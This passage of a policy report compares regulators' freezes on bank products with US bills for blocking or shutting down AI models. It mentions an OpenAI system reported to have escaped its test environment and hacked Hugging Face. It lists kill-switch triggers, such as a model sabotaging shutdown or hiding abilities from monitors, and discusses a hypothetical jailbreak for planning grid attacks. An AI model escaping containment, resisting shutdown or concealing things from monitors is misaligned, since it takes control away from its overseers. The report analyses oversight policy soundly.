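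The logic is sound if later review is good enough. Later review may not be enough for a company that is losing a product launch, because the market can change before there is a final order to appeal. Even a challenge filed within the ten days can be delayed. Stevens mentions in a footnote that MCorp had challenged the three temporary orders in time, but the district court paused that challenge until the Supreme Court case was over. More than three years after the orders, no court had decided whether they were lawful.

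Constitutional objections don't necessarily help either. A banker named Burgess argued that the FDIC's in-house judges had too much protection from removal and that he was entitled to a jury. He won an injunction in the district court, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled that section 1818(i)(1) applied as written and that he had to wait for the FDIC's final order, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

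### The FDIC's letters on crypto

The FDIC asked banks to hold back on crypto assets (digital assets, such as bitcoin, that rely on cryptography) without using any of these formal powers. It did so in what became known as pause letters, sent between March 2022 and May 2023. The banks' plans included storing crypto assets for customers, lending against them, and helping customers trade them through another company.

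The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) is the best account of the letters, because the office had access to the agency's files and had no stake in the banks' plans. The FDIC asked the banks not to proceed with planned activities or expand existing ones, and to send it more information. It wanted to assess how the activities would affect the banks' safety, consumers and financial stability before giving the banks "supervisory feedback".

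Grewal (2025), the chief lawyer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, described a stricter policy in testimony to Congress. He quoted the FDIC as directing banks to "pause all crypto asset-related activity", whatever its type or importance. Coinbase had an obvious interest in portraying the policy as a general ban, and the inspector general's description suggests that banks had more freedom to continue what they were already doing. Both accounts could be accurate, since the letters went to different banks over 14 months and may have differed.

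Grewal also accused the FDIC of hiding the policy. In January 2023, the FDIC and other regulators declared that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. That statement was about whom a bank may serve, while most of the plans in question concerned the bank's own activities. But a banker who had received a pause letter would probably have found it hard to believe.

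In April 2022 the FDIC also asked every bank it supervised to notify it of any crypto activity, and promised relevant feedback "in a timely manner". By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were interested in crypto or already engaged in it. The FDIC sent the pause letters to 24 banks.

The inspector general criticised the FDIC's handling of the letters because it had set no expected timeframe for reviewing the information and replying, and had not described what would count as the end of the review. A bank could therefore answer every question and still not know whether it was waiting for a decision. By August 2023 only some of the banks with pause letters had received feedback on their plans. In *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto*, bankregblog found it strange that a number of them seemed never to have received the feedback the FDIC had asked them to wait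 for.

The FDIC gave the banks no deadline for its reply, whereas the FDA has 30 days to reply to a drug company under a clinical hold. The FDIC could hardly have set a firm deadline in March 2022, when it had only just formed a working group on crypto risks, but it could have told each bank when to expect a progress report.

The inspector general also found that the FDIC had not completed an assessment of how significant the crypto risks were. So the agency was asking for time in its letters because it didn't yet understand a whole class of activity, not because it knew of a fault in a product or weak controls at a particular bank. That can justify a short pause, but it becomes a weaker reason each month because the agency controls how fast it learns.

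The FDIC's caution had some basis. The total market value of crypto assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. Silvergate Bank and Signature Bank, which both held deposits from many crypto companies, closed in March 2023. The 24 banks avoided any losses they would have made by expanding into that market, though nobody can say how large those would have been. But the main trouble at Silvergate and Signature was that depositors withdrew their money, which a ban on launching crypto services would not have prevented.

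The FDIC's letters were requests, like the White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, and a bank could legally refuse. But the FDIC could then have criticised the bank in its next examination, lowered its management rating or opened cease-and-desist proceedings. Refusing was therefore worth the risk only to a bank that badly wanted to offer a crypto product.

### How the letters became public

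The public version of the inspector general's report left out how many banks had received letters and how many had got an answer. The FDIC's senior management had asked for the redactions, citing Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers records about the examination and condition of banks.

Coinbase hired a research firm, History Associates, to request the letters themselves. The FDIC refused, and the firm sued in federal court in Washington in June 2024. The FDIC released redacted copies that December. Judge Ana Reyes thought the agency had redacted far too much and ordered it to redo the redactions, so more of the text became public in January 2025.

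Travis Hill became acting chairman of the FDIC when President Trump took office, and on February 5, 2025 the agency published a much larger set of documents. FDIC (2025) contains 790 pages, made up of 64 records of the agency's correspondence with the 24 banks and 111 records about the crypto activities of other institutions. Hill said that banks had almost always met resistance, including repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that most had given up. His summary is not neutral, because he had criticised the policy before he took charge, but it agrees with the inspector general's finding that the review had no clear end.

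On March 28, 2025, the FDIC withdrew its 2022 instruction that banks notify it before engaging in crypto activities. Banks could now engage in legally permitted ones without the agency's prior approval, as long as they managed the risks properly.

The pause lasted up to three years for the earliest recipients. It ended after an election and a change of chairman, with little sign that the banks had met a standard or that the FDIC had finished measuring the risks. When a regulator does not say what would end a restriction, its next leaders can drop it as easily as it was imposed, whether or not the original worry was right.

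The lawsuit obtained only records and did not test whether the FDIC had been entitled to ask for the pause. No bank brought a challenge.

### India's ban on new digital launches by HDFC Bank

The digital services of HDFC Bank, India's largest private bank, broke down repeatedly while it was signing up large numbers of digital customers. A new mobile app failed soon after its launch in November 2018, and the bank had to bring back the old one. In December 2019 many customers could not log in for about two days. On November 21, 2020 a power failure at the bank's main data centre interrupted internet banking and payments.

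The Reserve Bank of India issued an order on December 2, 2020, which HDFC Bank disclosed to the stock exchanges the next day. It cited outages over the previous two years, including the one in November. The bank had to stop two things temporarily:

- all launches under Digital 2.0, its programme of new digital services, and of other new software meant to bring in business;
- signing up new credit card customers.

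The Reserve Bank ordered HDFC Bank to stop, and the bank obeyed, although its filing said the Reserve Bank had "advised" it to do so. Indian law lets the Reserve Bank give banks binding directions to protect depositors or the public interest. The order also required HDFC Bank's board to examine the lapses and decide who was accountable.

The order had little effect on existing customers, who could still use their cards, the app and internet banking. The bank could also still take deposits and make loans. Shaktikanta Das, then the Reserve Bank's governor, said two days after the order that customers could not be left in difficulty for hours, and that the bank needed to strengthen its systems before expanding further.

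The outages were a clear reason to stop new software launches, because every launch changes systems that are already unreliable and brings them more traffic. They were a weaker reason to stop issuing credit cards, since a new cardholder adds some load but probably not enough to make a data centre fail. The Reserve Bank may have chosen cards because the bank was the market leader and would quickly lose business. If so, this part of the ban protected customers only indirectly, by putting pressure on the bank's managers.

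To have the ban lifted, the bank had to satisfactorily address the Reserve Bank's main criticisms, which were not public. In February 2021 the Reserve Bank appointed an outside technology firm to audit all the bank's computer systems at the bank's expense. An outside audit gives a regulator better evidence than a company's own assurance, and a regulator without engineers can hire a firm that has them.

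The Reserve Bank lifted the ban in stages. It allowed new credit cards again on August 17, 2021, after eight and a half months, and new digital launches on March 11, 2022, more than 15 months after the order. Starting with cards was sensible because it let the bank add customers to a known product before it added new software. The bank's app had failed again for a time in June 2021, so the regulator evidently did not require a perfect record before it relaxed the first restriction.

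The ban reduced HDFC Bank's lead in credit cards. Its cards in use fell from about 15.4 million at the end of 2020 to about 14.8 million by the middle of 2021, while rivals such as ICICI Bank kept adding customers. The bank's overall profit still rose by about 18% in the year to March 2021, and it issued some 400,000 new cards in roughly the first month after the card ban ended. The loss from delaying Digital 2.0 is harder to measure, since no one knows how many customers the delayed services would have attracted.

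The Reserve Bank apparently thought the ban on HDFC Bank had worked, because it used much the same method against Kotak Mahindra Bank in 2024. It is less clear that the ban frightened other banks into fixing their systems, since examiners found serious problems at Kotak within a year of the ban ending.

### Singapore's six-month pause at DBS

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, faced similar trouble at DBS, Singapore's largest bank. DBS's digital services broke down for about two days in November 2021. In response, MAS required the bank to hold about S$930 million more capital, but didn't stop it from launching anything.

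Despite that, DBS had a worse year in 2023. Software bugs brought down its digital services in March, and a coding mistake in a maintenance program did so again in May. MAS raised the total extra capital DBS had to hold to about S$1.6 billion. On October 14 the cooling system failed at a data centre that DBS and Citibank both used, and a fault in DBS's network settings kept it from switching smoothly to its backup. Customers of the two banks could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions.

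An independent review, which MAS had required after the earlier failures, found weaknesses in how DBS kept its systems running, handled incidents, managed software changes and oversaw technology risks. On November 1, 2023, MAS barred DBS for six months from acquiring new business ventures or making non-essential changes to its computer systems. DBS could still make changes needed for security, legal compliance and risk management. MAS also barred it from closing branches or cash machines in Singapore during that period.

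Customers kept every existing service, and the last condition protected their alternatives if the app failed again. The exception for security and risk work was essential, because a regulator that forbids all changes may also block the repairs it wants. The general freeze on changes suited the failures in March and May, which both began in software. It suited the October failure less well, because that one involved data centre cooling, and the freeze could help only by giving the bank's engineers more time to fix the backup.

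Unlike the Reserve Bank of India, MAS set an end date for its pause, but it did not promise to lift the pause then. At six months it would review DBS's progress, and it could extend the pause, change the capital requirement or take further action. DBS had a date to aim for and a plan of repairs to complete, but MAS did not publish a score or test that would guarantee an end to the pause.

On April 30, 2024, MAS announced that it would not extend the pause because DBS had made substantial progress. It kept the extra capital requirement until it could see whether the changes worked over time. Regulators lifting a freeze often have to decide whether repairs are complete before anyone can know whether they will last. By keeping the capital requirement, MAS could let the bank innovate again without lifting every restriction at once.

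The pause had little visible financial effect on DBS. The bank set aside S$80 million to improve its systems, less than 1% of its record 2023 profit of S$10.3 billion. The effect on its managers was more noticeable. The board cut chief executive Piyush Gupta's variable pay for 2023 by 30%, or about S$4.1 million, and reduced the pay of other senior managers. The extra capital had not prevented the failures of 2023, so the order's most important effect may have been to make executives personally answerable for a technical problem.

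### Why banks seldom sue their supervisors

HDFC Bank and DBS both publicly accepted their restrictions and promised to do the required work. Neither went to court. An Indian bank can ask a High Court to review a Reserve Bank order, but HDFC Bank would have had to argue that its systems were good enough soon after a power failure had shut them down.

A US bank has less access to the courts, because of the bar in section 1818(i)(1). The bar may not cover a pause letter, which is not a formal notice or order under that section. But a bank that sued over a letter under the Administrative Procedure Act would have to show that the letter was final agency action. The FDIC could have answered that it was still reviewing the bank's plans and had decided nothing. Because there was no deadline, which the inspector general criticised, the FDIC could have given that answer for as long as the review continued.

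A bank might also gain little from winning in court. The supervisor will examine it again, usually within 12 to 18 months, and much of an examination depends on judgement. Even without any spite, examiners may want more documents about the next risk from a management team that has just sued over the last one, and a lower management rating can block expansion across the whole group. A drug company also has to deal with the FDA again, but the FDA does not rate the company's managers.

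Publicity can also harm a bank. Depositors who learn that a supervisor considers their bank unsafe may withdraw their money, and large enough withdrawals can close a bank even if it was right about the dispute. Formal proceedings make this more likely, because agencies generally have to publish final orders and enforceable written agreements each month, and hearings are normally open to the public. A bank can avoid this publicity by agreeing privately to the supervisor's request. A consent order is public, but it spares the bank a contested hearing in exchange for giving up its right to appeal.

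Confidentiality also disadvantages banks. In the United States, examination reports and ratings belong to the agency, and a bank generally may not disclose them without permission. A bank that received a pause letter could not simply publish it. The 24 banks also had no easy way to identify one another, so they could not compare letters or show that the FDIC was treating similar plans differently. Coinbase could make the dispute public because the FDIC did not supervise it.

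There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Examiners learn about borrowers' finances and about weaknesses that thieves could exploit, and banks speak more openly when their answers stay private. A short, private pause may also let a bank fix a fault without frightening anyone. But these reasons apply mainly to facts about a particular bank. They don't explain why the FDIC could not have published its general questions about crypto, or the number of banks it had asked to wait.

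Banks can appeal inside the agency instead. In 1994 Congress required each federal banking agency to set up an independent internal process for reviewing important supervisory decisions, with safeguards against retaliation. Banks have rarely used this process. The reviewers work for the same agency as the examiners, and the bank still has to deal with those examiners afterwards.

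## Proposed US laws on blocking a model's release

Bank supervisors restrict new products under statutes written for the purpose. Congress has given no one a similar power over AI models, so the Commerce Department relied on export law for its order against Fable 5. As Rasser notes, Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over that order also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A statute written for AI would remove that objection. Several proposals appeared between June and October 2026, but none had become law by early December.

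### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have led the Senate talks on an AI bill. They have not published its text, so what is known of its terms comes from anonymous aides and lobbyists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

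Under a proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable", and negotiators were still debating what part the courts would play in blocking a model. A model normally stays off the market during the case if the developer has to sue to release it, but stays on sale if the government has to sue to block it.

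### Should a judge or an agency decide first?

Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the government can block a release. In a framework published on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, it asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. After the order, it repeated that the government should have this power, but under a fair process "grounded in technical facts", according to S&P Global.

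In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The June framework had included a fourth source, AI that speeds up the development of AI.

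Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce but paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce. To stop the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC to suspend it. No federal agency could halt a model on its own. Published accounts of the draft do not give the standard of proof Commerce would have to meet.

The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order before anyone went to court. The Secretary could do so on a preliminary determination that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even without a technical assessment. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem,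 unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. To keep the restriction beyond 45 days, he would need a written finding with facts and reasons.

Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. If the developer asked him to rescind the order, he would have 14 days to answer. The developer could also request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, which in June could have kept Mythos 5 available to vetted organisations while Commerce examined Fable 5.

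Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Before the draft, Anthropic's objection to an ongoing injunction power for Commerce had helped hold up the Senate talks, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relies on another outlet's anonymous sources.

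The best argument for going to court first is that a company would not lose its product until someone outside the government had examined the evidence. Lutnick's letter contained no facts about the jailbreak, so a judge would be very unlikely to have suspended two models based on it. The main argument against going to court first is the delay. It could be short if Anthropic's draft still allows temporary restraining orders, which federal judges can issue within hours, but Commerce would have to turn a tip, possibly a classified one, into evidence before it could stop anything.

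Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken order could cost the developer 45 days of sales. That seems preferable when an attack could happen within days, because lost sales are easier to recover from than a disabled power grid. But 45 days is a long time for an order that needs no technical assessment.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Days earlier, an OpenAI system had broken out of its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

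The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use these controls, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a model, or interference with one;
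- conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The sponsors described a broader power than the bill's text grants. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they said the department could slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text requires that an incident has already happened, although three of the four kinds of incident need not have hurt anyone. It doesn't specify how much evidence the Secretary would need.

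Incidents during red-teaming or "other structured testing" don't count. This exception might cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Officials could argue that the test stopped being structured once the system escaped, but OpenAI could dispute that.

Anthropic opposes requiring developers to build switches that shut down an entire model, according to CNA. It prefers to disable a single misbehaving AI agent or cut off one customer, and argues that this would be more effective. The bill already allows some of this, because an order must be proportionate to the incident and the controls include suspending a single account.

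### Approval before release

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would go much further. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a Department of Artificial Intelligence would then have to approve qualifying models before deployment. Under this licensing rule, officials could keep a model off the market without proving it dangerous. The department could also order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

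The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. It includes AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say models already on sale do so. The department could then face an argument over whether it had to ban them.

Rasser also wants a 30-day review before release, carried out by a new agency built around CAISI. The agency would also carry out his proposed 72-hour emergency reviews. A temporary order could last beyond 30 days only with an independently validated written finding. For moderate risks of misuse, he would let a developer release its model with narrower access and more logging. He would reserve temporary restrictions for models with dangerous abilities and safeguards that users could bypass.

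Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because officials would check one specific claim against tests they had already run. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, which suggests the idea is feasible, but it has only about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

### Time limits, appeals and penalties

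| Proposal | Time limit on an order | Review | Penalty for defying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Not reported | Developer may sue in federal court | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | A judge decides before any suspension | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington, DC | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |
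| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Petition to the department within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced models until the regulator is ready | Not reported | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations; forfeiture of assets |
| Rasser's proposal | Lapses after 30 days without a written determination | Court review | Not specified |

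An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could be hard to end. A petition from the developer would not suspend the order, and would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The appeals court in Washington could then review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no condition for lifting the order.

The fines may also be too small to deter the richest companies. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so a $20 million fine would be roughly 15% of one day's revenue. The prospect of criminal charges under the FRONTIER Act would probably deter its managers more.

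### One jailbreak report under four bills

Suppose a developer releases a new model on Monday. On Thursday, a respected security firm tells the Commerce Department that it has found a jailbreak that gets the model to plan attacks on power grids. Nobody else has reproduced the jailbreak yet, and nobody has been harmed.

Under the Senate draft, Commerce could get the information it most needed by demanding proof of the developer's precautions and sending auditors to try the jailbreak. The senators have not settled the terms that would determine whether Commerce could stop sales in the meantime. The jailbreak alone might not show a breach of the duty of care, because a careful developer can still miss a jailbreak. The reported power to block a model's "release" may also not cover a product that has been on sale for three days.

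Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could go to court at once, but it would have to persuade a judge that the model posed an imminent danger of a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 casualties. An unconfirmed report about what a model can do is weak evidence that anyone is about to use it that way. The judge would probably want confirmation first, and the model would stay on sale until then. Commerce would have a much stronger case if CAISI reproduced the jailbreak and there were signs that attackers were already using it.

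Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could do very little. The firm found the flaw in testing, which the bill excludes, and no incident has happened outside testing. Officials might argue that a jailbroken model fits the definition of a loss of control because it pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but they would still need an example from real use.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department more freedom. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a model that can already cause a disaster might qualify even if no attack is under way. The Secretary could stop the model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary view of the evidence, but would normally have to let the developer try to fix the flaw first.

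The developer might reply, as Anthropic did in June, that users can get the same help from rival models. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this argument by excluding risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model) does not count as a source.

### Objections and replies

Critics of any such power fear that officials would use it against companies they dislike, as many suspected they had in June. Rasser replies that the present system is worse, because a rival's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the Fable 5 shutdown and nobody independent checked the claim. He would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and require unclassified findings. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who runs the scheme and could issue an order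 without that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office.

A new law would help less if officials could still restrict models under existing ones. The FRONTIER Act would be the only federal means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could claim that this is a different ground and so use an older law. Anthropic's draft seems to prevent this better, because it would bar Commerce from halting a model without a judge and bar every other federal agency from halting one at all.

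The free-speech objection is less developed. Anthropic invoked the First Amendment in its lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*, but that case was not about a ban on releasing a model. Legion's argument about informational materials relied on a limit in IEEPA that Congress could leave out of a new statute.

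Congress must account for the First Amendment. If courts treated a model's answers as protected expression, an order against releasing it could be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A law requiring the government to go to court first would meet that standard more easily than one allowing a 45-day agency order. The government would probably reply that it is restricting a tool for attacks, regardless of the opinions the model expresses.

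Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing every model than to emergency orders, which would affect few models. Rasser argues that his 30-day review would run mostly alongside the testing that developers already do, and that companies can plan for a delay they know about. He also thinks that sudden shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese models, while a trusted American review could become a selling point. That selling point is plausible for governments and banks, but less convincing for a start-up that wants the cheapest capable model today. No order under these proposals could recall Chinese weights that people had already downloaded.

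Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that the thresholds are too high ever to be met. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. But Anthropic's draft covers the danger of future harm, so officials would not have to wait for casualties. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle to blocking a release, because testers can show what a model can do but can rarely show that someone is about to do it.

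Some advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic then promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In an October 15 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic had described the test more loosely, writing that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses "a serious risk".

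### State laws and New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer than Congress to forbidding dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before the law was final appear to have removed this ban. They made the law similar to California's SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

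Federal law might override what remains of the state laws. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause targets the RAISE Act, SB 53 and an Illinois law, among others. The clause covers transparency, audits and incident reporting but doesn't mention bans on deployment, so states might still be able to ban deployment. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

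### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse unless a member reintroduces them.

- The Senate draft remains unpublished. The talks had reached a standstill by late September, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He will lose the committee chair in January.
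- Anthropic's draft has no known sponsor in Congress.
- The FRONTIER Act is still in committee. Trahan is rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes.
- The AI Kill Switch Act is also in committee. Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
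- The Sanders–Casar bill was in committee in November, and Sanders continued to argue for a ban in the Senate in December.
- Rasser's proposal has not become a bill.

President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Democrats would also have to agree among themselves, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

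## How the cases compare

Congress has passed none of these proposals, so the evidence on how freezes work comes from orders and requests that officials have issued and from one US banking rule that applies automatically.

| Case | Who imposed it | Evidence | What it covered | Duration set in advance | Lifting condition | Review | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US, 2026) | Commerce Secretary | A reported jailbreak; no facts in the letter | Two models, for foreigners; in effect for everyone | None | None stated | A customer sued, then dropped the case | 18 days |
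| GPT-5.6 (US, 2026, a request) | Two White House offices | The model's general cyber ability | Everyone except about 20 partners | None published | Officials' clearance after tests | No formal decision to challenge | 13 days |
| ChatGPT (Italy, 2023) | Data protection authority | Four suspected breaches of data law | Service in Italy | None | Seven published measures | Court, within 60 days; not used | 29 days |
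| DeepSeek (Italy, 2025) | Data protection authority | Breaches of data law; a dismissive reply | Italian users' data | Permanent | None | Court | Reportedly continuing |
| Boeing 737 MAX (US, 2019) | FAA | Two similar crashes | All US flights | None | None at first; later a list of repairs | Appeals court, within 60 days | 20 months |
| DC-10 (US, 1979) | FAA | A crash, then cracks in other aircraft | All US aircraft of the type, then foreign ones too | None | Inspection and safer maintenance | Appeals court, which found the foreign ban illegal | 37 days |
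| Tradipitant (US, 2018) | FDA | Missing long-term safety data | Trials longer than 12 weeks | None | A nine-month animal study | FDA, then a court, which upheld the hold | About seven years for motion sickness |
| Elevidys (US, 2025, a request) | FDA | Deaths from liver failure | All shipments | None | None stated | No formal decision to challenge | About six days for patients who can walk |
| Crypto services at 24 banks (US, 2022–23, requests) | FDIC | Uncertainty about a whole activity | New or expanded crypto services | None | None stated | No formal order to appeal | Up to three years |
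| HDFC Bank (India, 2020) | Reserve Bank of India | Outages over two years | Digital launches and new card customers | None | Main criticisms addressed | High Court; not used | 8½ months for cards, 15 for launches |
| DBS (Singapore, 2023) | MAS | Repeated outages and an outside review | New ventures and non-essential system changes | Six months, extendable | Progress on repairs | Not used | Six months |
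| US bank short of capital (standing rule) | Statute | Reported capital | New lines of business without approval | None | Enough capital | Very limited | Varies |

### Faulty products and weak firms

The freezes on the MAX, the DC-10, tradipitant, Elevidys and Fable 5 were product-based. Those on HDFC Bank, DBS and undercapitalised US banks were firm-based. The other cases are harder to classify. Italy's regulator stopped particular chatbots, but its objection was to how their developers handled data. The White House limited GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, without claiming that anything was wrong with it. The FDIC had doubts about a whole class of activity.

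To justify a product-based freeze, a regulator needs evidence that the product has a particular fault and that other copies probably share it. One incident can be enough if it reveals how the fault works. A firm-based freeze requires evidence of a pattern of failures, since even a well-run company has an occasional one. MAS let DBS keep launching products after its 2021 outage and stopped it only after several more outages. By this standard, the jailbreak was relevant evidence about Fable 5 but very weak evidence of how well Anthropic was run.

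A product-based freeze can end once the company has fixed the fault and someone has tested the fix. A regulator that doubts the firm itself has to find out whether new controls keep working, which usually takes months and an outside reviewer. The length of the product-based freezes depended more on how quickly someone could produce the missing evidence than on the number of deaths. The DC-10 crash killed 273 people, but the plane returned to service after 37 days because inspectors could check for cracks. The FDA never showed that tradipitant was dangerous, but part of its hold on the drug lasted about seven years because Vanda refused to run the animal study.

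Officials can also use a suspected fault in a product to get promises about the firm's wider conduct. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter in which Lutnick withdrew the export controls. He cited Anthropic's promises about releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". The government had published no evidence that the company's own controls were weak, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse.

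The FAA had better grounds for taking over the certification of each new MAX, because Boeing had misdescribed MCAS to the agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. Of these employees, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. A regulator could collect this kind of evidence about an AI developer before anything goes wrong.

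Ball and Ramakrishnan give another reason to base standing rules on the firm, which is that a law covering only models above a certain amount of training computation can miss dangerous ones. OpenAI's small o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 California bill, yet it could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead covering developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing. This problem matters less in an emergency, when officials can name the model, as Lutnick did.

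A regulator can also combine the two approaches. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval scheme for frontier AI that borrows from both the FAA's certification of factories and the FDA's staged drug trials. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes supervisors who would routinely assess a developer, and cites a proposal to let them prohibit, delay, modify or undo the release of a particular model.

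### Who has to prove what

Officials usually have to justify imposing a freeze, but once it is in place, the company has to justify its return to the market. The freeze also changes what happens if the regulator does nothing. An aircraft in service keeps flying unless the FAA grounds it, and then it stays grounded until the FAA lifts the order. Likewise, a drug trial can continue unless the FDA puts it on hold, and then it can't resume until the FDA lifts the hold. A US bank short of capital needs approval for new business even without an order, so its regulator can block that business by doing nothing.

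Fable 5 went on sale without anyone's permission but then needed Lutnick's permission to return. A weak case for an order can therefore have a lasting effect, since officials need the evidence only once and can then wait for the company to act. Rasser's proposal and the FRONTIER Act would set time limits, so an order would eventually lapse if officials did nothing. California's proposal would require state officials to have "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and to rescind the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News, though someone would still have to decide when it had.

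There are good reasons to put more of the burden of proof on developers, who have the evidence and the staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends that developers prove the safety of foundation models at "approval gates", as makers of drugs and medical devices do. The same paper puts the staff of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority at more than 1,000. CAISI has about 30, and an office that small could hardly prove the case against every dangerous model.

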